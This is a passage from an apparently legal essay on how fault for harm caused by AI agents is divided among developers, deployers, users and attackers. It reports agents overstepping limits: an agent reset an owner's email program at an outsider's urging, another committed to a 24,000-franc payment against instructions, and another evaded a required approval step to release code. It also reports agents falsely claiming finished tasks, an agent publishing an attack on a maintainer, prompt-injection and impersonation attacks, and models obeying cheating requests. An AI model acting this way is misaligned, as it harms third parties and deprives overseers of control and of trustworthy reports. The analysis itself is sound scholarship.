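In the PocketOS case, one agent went wrong without outside interference. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) examined what can happen when outsiders can talk to an agent. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine, rewrite its own instructions, and communicate by email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to break them.

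The study describes eleven cases of failure. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when a stranger asked for it directly, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. Another gave an outsider details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Someone posing as an owner got an agent to delete its memory and instruction files. Some agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would mislead any deployer relying on their reports.

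In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After the researcher pressed it further and twice approved a reset, it reset the owner's email program on its machine. The owner had to set the program up again, and the secret email was still on the provider's server. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lay with the researcher who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model. Because the researcher knew that the reset was drastic and pressed on, they would normally bear a substantial share of the fault. The owner's share would depend on why an outsider could give the agent orders.

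The study also records five cases in which the agents resisted, for instance by refusing to forge an email's sender or to spread hostile instructions to other agents. These five cases and the eleven failures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because Shapira and colleagues were trying to find out which failures were possible, not how common they are. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers had tried the impersonation and failed before one of them succeeded.

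A plaintiff could therefore use the study to show that a deployer should have foreseen a kind of failure, but not that the failure was likely on a given day. An OpenClaw agent installed on a personal computer can by default reach every file and credential on it, which is more than the researchers' isolated machines exposed. This weakens the objection a deployer could raise that no sensible business would give an agent access as unrestricted as in the study.

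### When an attacker gives the agent its instructions

When a prompt injection causes harm, the attacker is most to blame. A deployer may argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. American courts generally reject this argument if the earlier conduct was careless because it risked such a crime. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove off in it and ran somebody over. A federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable. Courts elsewhere have disagreed in similar cases, often because they thought a thief's bad driving was harder to foresee than the theft.

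Pennsylvania's supreme court applied the principle to hackers in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Criminals had stolen the personal data of 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that their employer had stored the data on an internet-connected system without adequate security. The court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of the data, and that the theft did not remove this duty, because weak security makes such theft more likely. It also allowed a negligence claim for purely economic loss, which is often the only kind of loss an agent causes.

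By the same reasoning, a company that lets its agent read email from anyone and make payments without approval should usually remain at fault when a hostile email triggers a payment. But if the attacker instead bribed an employee to change the agent's instructions, the lack of an email filter would not make the company liable, because a filter would not have prevented that. A deployer that took every reasonable precaution does not need the doctrine of superseding cause, because it was not at fault.

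Shapira and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a structural feature of current agents. The owner's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which has authority. A deployer can therefore hardly claim to be surprised by an attack, but it can't be expected to stop every one either. The better test of care is how well it limited what a successful attack could do. One practical limit is Meta's "Rule of Two", which Shapira and colleagues cite. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities: to read untrusted material, to reach private data or sensitive systems, and to change things or communicate with the outside world.

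Supervising an agent that needs all three can be cheap. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and 20 suppliers a month email to say that their bank details have changed. If an employee who earns $50 an hour takes five minutes to phone each supplier, the calls cost about $83 a month. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and the average loss is $60,000, the calls prevent up to $1,200 of expected loss a month. These figures are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different to justify a deployer's skipping the calls.

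Under the Restatement's exception to several liability, a careless deployer may have to pay the attacker's share too. British courts are more reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate wrong. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect a fire. Lord Goff suggested an exception for a defendant who creates a source of danger that others might foreseeably set off. An agent that obeys strangers and has access to a bank account might be such a danger, but no reported case has tested this.

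### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A business can also be liable for what its AI system tells customers, even when no attacker is involved. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as it explained on a web page that the chatbot linked to, and it refused Moffatt the refund.

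In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected Air Canada's argument that it could not be held liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

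The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's argument that Moffatt could have checked the linked page. The airline did not explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. A company whose agent gives a wrong answer would face the same difficulty if it defended itself by pointing to a correct statement elsewhere.

Air Canada lost *Moffatt* because of its own carelessness, though some commentary treats the decision as making companies automatically liable for their AI systems. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal did not have to divide the blame, because the claim was only against the airline. Another deployer could show what tests it had run, or bring the company that built the system into the case.

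### Use outside the intended purpose

The deployer's choice of task also matters. Suppose a pharmacy buys an agent sold for answering questions about parcel deliveries and uses it to answer questions about drug interactions. The developer never tested the agent for that use, so the pharmacy has to test it itself.

Using a product for a purpose other than its intended one is not careless in itself. Doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions the regulator has not approved them for, and this can be good practice if the evidence supports it. The pharmacy might test the agent on 500 past questions and have a pharmacist check the answers. If the agent made no dangerous mistakes, its true rate of dangerous mistakes would probably be below 0.6% (roughly three divided by 500). But a pharmacy that answers 50,000 questions a year could still give up to 300 dangerous answers, so a careful one would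 keep a pharmacist involved.

The developer may still be responsible, because manufacturers generally have to anticipate foreseeable misuse. A ban on medical use in the terms of service would be a weak defence for a developer that knew a third of its customers were clinics. Colorado's AI legislation also takes account of a developer's intended uses. A general-purpose agent's intended purpose may be so broad that almost no use falls outside it. The argument then has to be about whether the deployer tested and supervised the agent properly for the job. At PocketOS, the agent was doing the kind of work Cursor sells it for, but the token was put to an unintended use.

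### Several agents with different owners

Harm can also arise from the interaction of agents that each work as intended. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were offering a book about flies for over a million dollars. The first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller planned to buy the first seller's copy and resell it. Either rule would have been harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round, and the higher one reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened. Nobody bought the book, but an agent with a purchasing account might have.

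AI agents interact in less predictable ways than pricing formulas. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an outsider asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. In another, an outsider had planted hostile rules in a document that an agent relied on, and the agent shared the document with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had then harmed someone, its owner might not have known where the rules came from.

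A court would have to ask whether each deployer should have expected other agents to respond to its agent. Sellers can hardly claim not to have expected competitors to use pricing software, and they could easily have set a maximum price. If the interaction was unforeseeable, nobody may be at fault, in which case the victim bears the loss.

When many agents contribute to a harm, it may not depend on any one of them, as in the example of the five data poisoners. Suppose 1,000 people's agents each check a small clinic's booking site once a minute, and the site crashes because it can handle only 500 requests a minute. An English judge dealt with a similar problem in *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), a dispute about a blocked passageway. He said that one wheelbarrow left in a passage may inconvenience nobody, but if a hundred people each leave one, none of them can use the defence that their own wheelbarrow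 did no harm.

That reasoning works better for a claim to have the obstruction removed than for a claim for money. To recover its losses under several liability, the clinic would have to sue 1,000 people for 0.1% each, and most of them would have had no reason to think that one request a minute was careless. If they all used the same product, the clinic would do better to sue the product's developer, which could have foreseen the combined traffic and limited how often every copy of the agent contacted the same site.

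## When do the user's instructions carry the fault?

The people whose agents overwhelmed the clinic's booking site had only asked for an appointment, and few courts would call that careless. Users deserve more blame when they deliberately use an agent to cause harm, set a lawful goal without considering how the agent could reach it, switch off a safeguard because it is slow, or act on the agent's output without checking it.

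When juries divide fault, they consider whether each party knew of the risk or intended harm, so a user who meant to cause harm should usually get the largest share. But a developer can share the fault in any of these situations if its product made the wrongdoing or the mistake too easy.

### Users who want the harm

If a user tells an agent to break into a competitor's computers and it does so, the user has committed a deliberate wrong, as if they had hired a burglar. Whether the developer is also at fault depends largely on whether it could have recognised and prevented the misuse.

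The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise this question about a chatbot. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI argues in one of the suits that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

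When a user describes a plan to a chatbot or an agent, the developer's computers hold a written record of it, whereas a shop that sells a crowbar rarely learns what the buyer means to do with it. The developer can argue that its staff cannot read hundreds of millions of conversations. A court would then probably have to decide whether the messages made the plan recognisable, and whether an automated check could have caught it at reasonable cost.

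Causation should be easier to prove against the developer of an agent than against the developer of a chatbot. A gunman can still carry out an attack after a chatbot refuses to help, but a user who lacks the skill to break into a computer may have no other way to do it if an agent refuses.

### Yao's test for a broad goal

Most users want something lawful and leave the details to the agent. For these cases Yao distinguishes three types of interaction, according to how the system's actions relate to the user's plan:

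- In pure tool use, the person controls each step, as with a search engine or a calculator. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In collaborative planning, the person and the system share the work. Either the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the system recommends something and the person carries it out.
- In autonomous drift, the agent changes its own intermediate goals or starts on something new without checking with the user. It ends up outside any plan the user could be said to have endorsed.

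One incident can include more than one type, so Yao would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm. They would use the interaction log to answer four questions:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it held?
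4. Did the step cross a high-risk line without confirmation, for example by being irreversible or by affecting a third party?

If the chain in question 2 exists, the step counts as collaborative planning even though nobody authorised it. If the agent was pursuing a new aim it never raised with the user, the step is drift. If the answer to question 4 is yes, the agent should have asked first, but the step's type stays the same.

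### The Davos sponsorship

In the Davos case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings. According to the New York Times article reprinted as The Star's *AI agents* (2026), the agent found people connected with the event, texted them and had a long exchange with a Swiss businessman. Heyneman woke up to find that it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, against his original instructions.

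Under Yao's test this is still collaborative planning, because buying a sponsorship was a way to get to speak at Davos. Yao would hold Heyneman responsible only if he controlled or knowingly approved the means. If he had given the agent a general power to sign contracts, he would bear part of the fault. Otherwise, liability could fall on the companies that let the agent negotiate without a spending limit or an approval step.

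Heyneman's agent ran on Tasklet, a product of the startup Shortwave. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told the Times that people might let an agent draft any number of emails but should stop it from sending any without checking first. A plaintiff could use this remark to show that Shortwave knew about the danger and the remedy. Shortwave could answer that the remark describes what users should do. The outcome would depend on Tasklet's default setting and how clearly Shortwave explained the choice.

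A more careful instruction would not always have helped. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked an agent to organise her email, and it began deleting thousands of messages. She had tried the same procedure in a test inbox for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that in the real inbox the agent lost her original instruction, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Yue called this a "rookie mistake", but it is hard to fault her wording when the agent had lost the instruction. If she was careless, it was in relying on a test in an inbox unlike her own.

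### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him, as Willison recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

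The person running the agent later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the operator's statement and Shambaugh's analysis of it. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

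The agent also had a personality file, which OpenClaw calls a "soul" document. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It also included an instruction not to be obnoxious, which slightly reduces the operator's fault.

The table applies Yao's questions to both cases.

| Question | Davos sponsorship | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
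| Did a person set a goal? | Yes, a speaking slot or meetings | Yes, fixing bugs and blogging about the work |
| Was the step a means to that goal? | Yes, sponsors may get to speak | Disputed: it may have been pressure to accept the code, or simply retaliation |
| Did the agent have permission? | It could negotiate, but the payment went against its instructions | It could publish posts, but nobody had approved a personal attack |
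| Did it cross a high-risk line without asking? | Yes, a large payment | Yes, public accusations against a third party |

In Yao's account, the Shambaugh case began as collaborative planning and moved towards drift when the agent wrote the post attacking Shambaugh. The decision to publish it without review then raised the question of design again. But Shambaugh thinks the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code. If so, it served the operator's goal and was not drift by Yao's test. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the post was drift, and the choice of legal comparison depends on that.

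Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. If the agent did act alone, the fault could still lie in different places. The operator may have written the combative lines, which would make the instructions careless. Or the agent may have added them, since OpenClaw's standard file invites an agent to edit its own personality. That would put more of the fault on OpenClaw's design, although the operator could still have read the file from time to time.

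### Contractors and straying employees

Yao compares a user who sets a goal and leaves the means open to someone who hires an independent contractor. A homeowner tells a roofing firm what to repair but not how, and is generally not liable if the firm drops a ladder on a neighbour's car. An employer, who controls how the work is done, is liable for an employee's carelessness.

Comparing a user to a homeowner who hires a roofer has two weaknesses. First, the right to control the work makes someone an employer, even if they don't use that right. Users can often watch an agent, restrict it and stop it halfway, which homeowners seldom do with roofers. Second, the homeowner's exemption makes sense partly because a neighbour who is harmed can sue the roofing firm, but nobody can sue an agent. Yao addresses this second problem by likening the developer to someone who equipped the contractor with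 dangerous tools. But a toolmaker is normally liable only if the tools were defective or the toolmaker was careless, so this comparison still depends on the tests for a defective design.

A homeowner who hires a contractor is still at fault for their own carelessness, such as choosing a firm known for dropping ladders. In the same way, a user would be at fault for continuing to use an agent after it has twice exceeded a spending limit.

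For drift, Yao uses the rule about employees who stray from their work. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master is not liable for a servant who is on "a frolic of his own", but remains liable if the servant only makes a small detour. Yao treats a drifting agent as being on a frolic, so the user is no longer responsible for its conduct, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that let the agent depart from the plan without checking.

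An operator who told an agent not to stand down and not to ask has a weak claim to be treated like the employer of a driver who slipped away to visit friends. It seems unfair to hold that employer liable because the driver was on a "frolic", a personal errand. Software has no personal errands, so something in its training, its instructions or the material it read must have led it off course, and the instructions may have been the user's.

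American courts sometimes hold employers liable for an employee's act that served no purpose of the employer's. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened valves that flooded its drydock. The Second Circuit held the government liable because damage by crew members going to and from the ship was a typical risk of the government's activity. By similar reasoning, a person who runs an agent that publishes unreviewed posts could be expected to bear the typical risks, including an unfair attack on somebody.

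### Authority to bind the user

Whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs is a separate question from who was at fault. A court applying American agency law would consider his agent's authority, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains how the usual categories of authority might apply to AI.

Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent. It can be express, as in a command or a permission setting, or implied, as when a user has repeatedly let the agent do the same kind of task. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal by knowingly accepting its benefits.

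Heyneman's agent had no actual authority if his instructions ruled out the payment. The Swiss businessman would then have to rely on apparent authority, which the agent could not create just by claiming to have authority. Connecting the agent to a messaging account in Heyneman's name might create it. Heyneman would probably not ratify the sponsorship by attending Davos on a separately bought pass, but he would by displaying his startup's logo among the sponsors.

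Software fits these rules badly. The businessman may have thought he was texting Heyneman himself, in which case he had no agent whose authority he could question. A court might treat the messages as Heyneman's own. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did.

Agency law also requires the agent's consent to act for the principal, and software cannot consent. A human agent who exceeds their authority usually has to compensate the outsider they dealt with, but an outsider who deals with software can claim only from the people behind it. A company that supplies software can more easily count as an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, which supplied screening tools, was the agent of the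 employers that used them.

Users also cannot authorise an agent to enter systems they do not own. Perplexity's Comet agent logged into people's Amazon accounts and shopped for them at their request, but without Amazon's permission. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop while Amazon's lawsuit continued, finding that Amazon would probably succeed under the main federal hacking statute. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

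### How the form of an instruction affects honesty

Some users don't specify how an agent should reach a goal because they would rather not know how it does so. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the form of the instruction makes this easier.

In the first study, 597 people each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. One group reported their own rolls. The others had a simple program report for them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing example reports to train it on, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

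| How people gave the instruction | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---:|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose training examples | 50% |
| Set the dial | 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same results. The dial figure may overstate the dishonesty, because any setting below full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. The stakes were also tiny, since the true rolls added up to 35 and a person who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents.

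Open-ended wording alone did not produce this effect. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, only about 25% asked for dishonesty, much the same as with written rules. They were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask other people. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid feeling dishonest when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it how. Turning a dial lets them do that without writing an explicit instruction to lie, such as "always report a six."

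The researchers then gave the instructions to human agents and to Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and compared how often each obeyed. In the die task and a second task about declaring income for tax, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although obeying paid better. The models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

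Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for later ones. Most models still cheated in the die task when given a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective remedy was a flat ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message.

Suppose an agent for expense claims has a vague goal setting, such as a slider from "accurate" to "maximum refund". Given these results, the developer should expect many users to choose the "maximum refund" end and some of the claims to be false. It could replace the slider with specific options, such as claiming every expense that has a receipt, and add a ban on invented expenses to every request.

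The slider also makes the user's intent harder to prove. Typing "make up some taxi fares" is evidence of fraud, but a user who chose "maximum refund" can say they expected only lawful claims. A jury could still find that user indifferent to the truth. The developer should share the fault, though, because it could predict how people would use the slider and profited from offering it.

### Users who switch off safeguards

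Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley, lets agents pay his parking tickets and text his friends and colleagues. He told the Times that agents will make mistakes, as human employees do. A user can accept that risk to their own money but not on behalf of the people who receive the texts.

American law makes the same distinction. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, people who knowingly accept a danger may lose some or all of their claim if it injures them, but the doctrine does not reduce a stranger's claim. Suppose an accountant turns off the approval step for outgoing email, and the agent sends a client's tax file to the wrong address. The client loses $40,000 and the accountant $10,000, and a jury finds the accountant 60% at fault and the developer 40%. The client can recover the full $40,000, including the developer's share of $16,000. The accountant can recover $4,000 in a state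 with pure comparative fault and nothing in most others.

The accountant's 60% depends on an informed choice. Claude Code's option to skip permission requests has a name that begins with "dangerously", so its users can hardly claim they weren't warned. A switch labelled "faster mode" would be much weaker evidence that the user understood the risk. Yao also points out that a single permission request at setup does little for an agent that then runs for weeks. The user may have been thinking only of the first day's tasks.

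How a user responds to a warning can matter more than the original instructions. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun learned of the negative reaction to the agent's published attack and told it only, "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared. Even a jury that excused the original instructions could find the operator at fault for leaving the agent running.

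### Misuse as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

A developer may argue that the user misused the product. OpenAI has raised this defence, citing its terms of use, in a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The case concerns a chatbot, but developers of agents will probably rely on similar terms.

The parents call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, discussed methods with him and validated his plans.

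OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the user's death. It argues in its filing that if anything can be called a cause, it was "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", Futurism reports. Under OpenAI's terms, users must not ask for advice about self-harm or treat the output as their only source of truth, according to TechSpot. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, Asianet Newsable reports.

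In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it was therefore the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can reduce the damages but does not end the claim, because a company that can predict a misuse can often design against it.

A manufacturer can be liable even when the user behaved recklessly, as in *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980). A drunk driver took a Mercury Cougar above 100 miles an hour, and the tread came off a tyre that was not safe at that speed. The Fifth Circuit held Ford liable for failing to give an adequate warning. Ford had promoted the car's performance and could expect some owners to drive it too fast.

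OpenAI would find it hard to call this use unforeseeable, since it had built a system to detect it, which flagged the 200 messages, and its terms show that it had thought of the possibility. The referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI, because they suggest that it took precautions. But the parents can reply that ChatGPT recognised the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. The earlier suicidal thoughts matter mainly to causation, meaning whether he would have died without ChatGPT. If a jury did consider his own fault, it would have to compare him with a reasonable person of his age and experience, not with an adult.

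In February 2026 the Superior Court ordered that the Raines' suit be coordinated with eleven others. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until a new judge took them over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the team of lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court had not yet ruled on the misuse defence.

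### The duty to check

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Yao emphasises that they had continued to defend the cases after others questioned whether the cases existed.

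The fine was for a breach of professional duty. The court did not divide fault between the lawyers and OpenAI, which was not a party. Yao considers how a court might do so. If the interface had presented the cases as retrieved from a database, with no sources and no sign of doubt, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. But the lawyers' reliance would have to be justified, and they could have looked up the cases in minutes. If the interface had labelled the citations as unverified and told users to check them, the lawyers would be mainly at fault.

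Ordinary customers have less of a duty to check what an AI tells them than experts do. Jake Moffatt, for example, did not have to check what Air Canada's chatbot told him against the airline's web page. The lawyers in *Mata* were experts whose job included checking the law, and a judge and an opposing party relied on them to do it.

A user who checks an AI's output can also protect strangers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found out that this was false and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement and ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes. If ChatGPT had been an agent posting to its own blog, nobody would have read the accusation before it was published.

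An agent that acts directly can remove the step where a person would normally check the work. A law firm that lets an agent file briefs without review makes its mistake when it sets the agent up, so it cannot defend itself by saying that nobody saw the fake citations. For long tasks, a complete check may take as long as doing the work by hand, and courts should not expect one. The office manager who asked for a cleaned customer database could not reasonably compare every record. But if the number of customers fell from 12,000 to 4,000, a glance at the total would have revealed the problem, and with a 30-day undo function the company could still have recovered the records.

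## Does unexpected behaviour by the agent relieve people of fault?

Sometimes an agent does something that nobody asked for, expected or had a realistic chance to stop. The companies and the user may then all argue that they were not careless, because people can only guard against what they can anticipate.

### The argument that nobody could have known

The argument is most persuasive when an agent gets round a precaution that looked adequate. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports the views of a working group of more than 20 people from the country's legal community and includes a real example. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's software, and the head of engineering had to approve the change before release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the approval step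 and released the fix. The company had a sensible safeguard, and nobody had told the agent to evade it.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn their own rules. People are traditionally held responsible for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of a learning machine writes the learning method, but neither the maker nor the operator can predict what the machine will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and that society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

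But people can control an agent without predicting its next step. The software company could have kept the credentials for releasing changes out of the agent's reach. Negligence also requires less knowledge than Matthias had in mind. A defendant who never thought about a danger is still careless if a reasonable person would have thought about it.

### Is the agent's act a superseding cause?

A defendant might admit to being careless but argue that the agent's act was a superseding cause, as companies argue about hackers. That doctrine usually concerns another person's deliberate act or an extraordinary natural event, whereas an agent's act is the operation of something the defendant built or put to work. Precautions are also often needed precisely because an agent might act unexpectedly.

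Courts have long dealt with strange behaviour by things that cannot be at fault. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a young employee was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room where a heater had an open flame. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back to the machine, which exploded and killed the employee. Mississippi's supreme court upheld the employer's liability. Using gasoline near an open flame risked an explosion, even though nobody could have predicted that a rat would cause it.

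Unexpected behaviour is a more plausible defence when the harm differs from the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. Suppose a deployer carelessly lets an agent read salary records, and the agent then wipes a supplier's server using a login that the deployer had protected properly. Access to salary records creates a risk of disclosure, not of wiped servers, so this carelessness should not make the deployer liable for the damage. The same would be true if an employee had wiped the server.

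### The kind of harm and the path to it

The main reply to the defence is that a defendant can generally be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if it came about in an unforeseeable way. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is the leading British case. Post Office workers left a manhole open under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, although the explosion was not.

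IMDA applies the rule to a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company running it may not have foreseen theft, but it would have foreseen that the agent could lose money through bad trades. On one view, the theft and the trading losses are both financial loss, so the agent's unusual method does not relieve the company of liability.

That example also shows a weakness in the rule, which is that the result depends on how specifically the harm is described. Bad trades usually hurt the company's own clients, while theft hurts strangers. If "financial loss" is specific enough, almost every expensive mistake by an agent is foreseeable. If the description has to be "theft from strangers' accounts", the first victim may lose their claim, while the tenth may win because the earlier thefts made another one foreseeable.

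Courts have disagreed about where to draw this line even for simple accidents. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a man nearby. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim, although the injury in both cases was a burn.

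The purpose of the missing precaution helps determine how to describe the harm. A spending limit protects against unwanted payments, whether the agent misreads an invoice or reasons its way to a bizarre purchase. If a careful deployer would have set a limit, "unwanted payments" is the right description of the harm, and the agent's reason for paying should not matter.

### Why general foreseeability does not divide fault

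Some members of the IMDA group went further and suggested that, because everyone now knows that agents behave unpredictably, everyone who builds or uses one may have foreseen and accepted that risk. Giving an agent more autonomy is also a choice that somebody makes.

This is a good reason to require all of them to take care, but it doesn't show who failed to take care, or how badly. Suppose an agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor, costing the company's business partner $100,000. The developer, the deployer and the user had all read that agents sometimes send things to the wrong person. If that knowledge were the only evidence, a jury would have no basis for treating them differently.

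More specific evidence can shift most of the fault to the developer and deployer. Suppose the user asked the agent only to send the list to Jordan, a colleague. The developer's tests had shown that the agent guessed an address in one of every 300 tasks when it could not open the contact list, and the deployer had switched off a filter that held back confidential attachments. The developer disregarded a particular warning and the deployer disregarded a particular safeguard, while the user knew only in general that agents make mistakes.

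In some countries, general foreseeability may not be enough to establish a duty of care. In Singapore, the victim also has to show a sufficiently close relationship with the defendant. The IMDA group doubted that a company selling a personal assistant would have such a relationship with every stranger its agent might harm. California starts from a broader principle. According to a California Legislature analysis of existing law, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause to others through a lack of ordinary care. The limits on claims for purely economic loss still apply.

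### What California's AB 316 bars

California has gone further by banning the simplest version of the defence. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". One California Legislature analysis of the bill gives the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient. The bill was meant to stop the developer or user from claiming that the system's independence absolves them.

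The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so a plaintiff still has to prove carelessness, a defect or some other wrong. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also present evidence of the comparative fault of other people or entities. The table shows how the law would probably treat some common arguments.

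| Defendant's argument | Likely treatment under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The agent deleted the records on its own, so we are not liable." | Barred |
| "The manager would have approved the deletion anyway." | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| "No test or earlier incident had pointed to this kind of harm." | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The deployer switched off the approval step." | Allowed, as evidence of comparative fault |
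| "The jury should assign 35% of the fault to the agent." | Probably barred, and an agent is not a legal person who could be at fault |

The first and third arguments are similar, because a developer could drop the word "autonomously", say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and have much the same defence. A court could distinguish them by asking for evidence. The barred argument needs only the fact that no human chose the act, while a proper foreseeability argument depends on what the developer tested, what had happened with similar products and what researchers had published. A developer that ran 10,000 varied tasks without seeing this kind of failure has evidence to show a jury, while a developer that ran no tests can point to little besides the agent's autonomy.

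### The attack on Hugging Face

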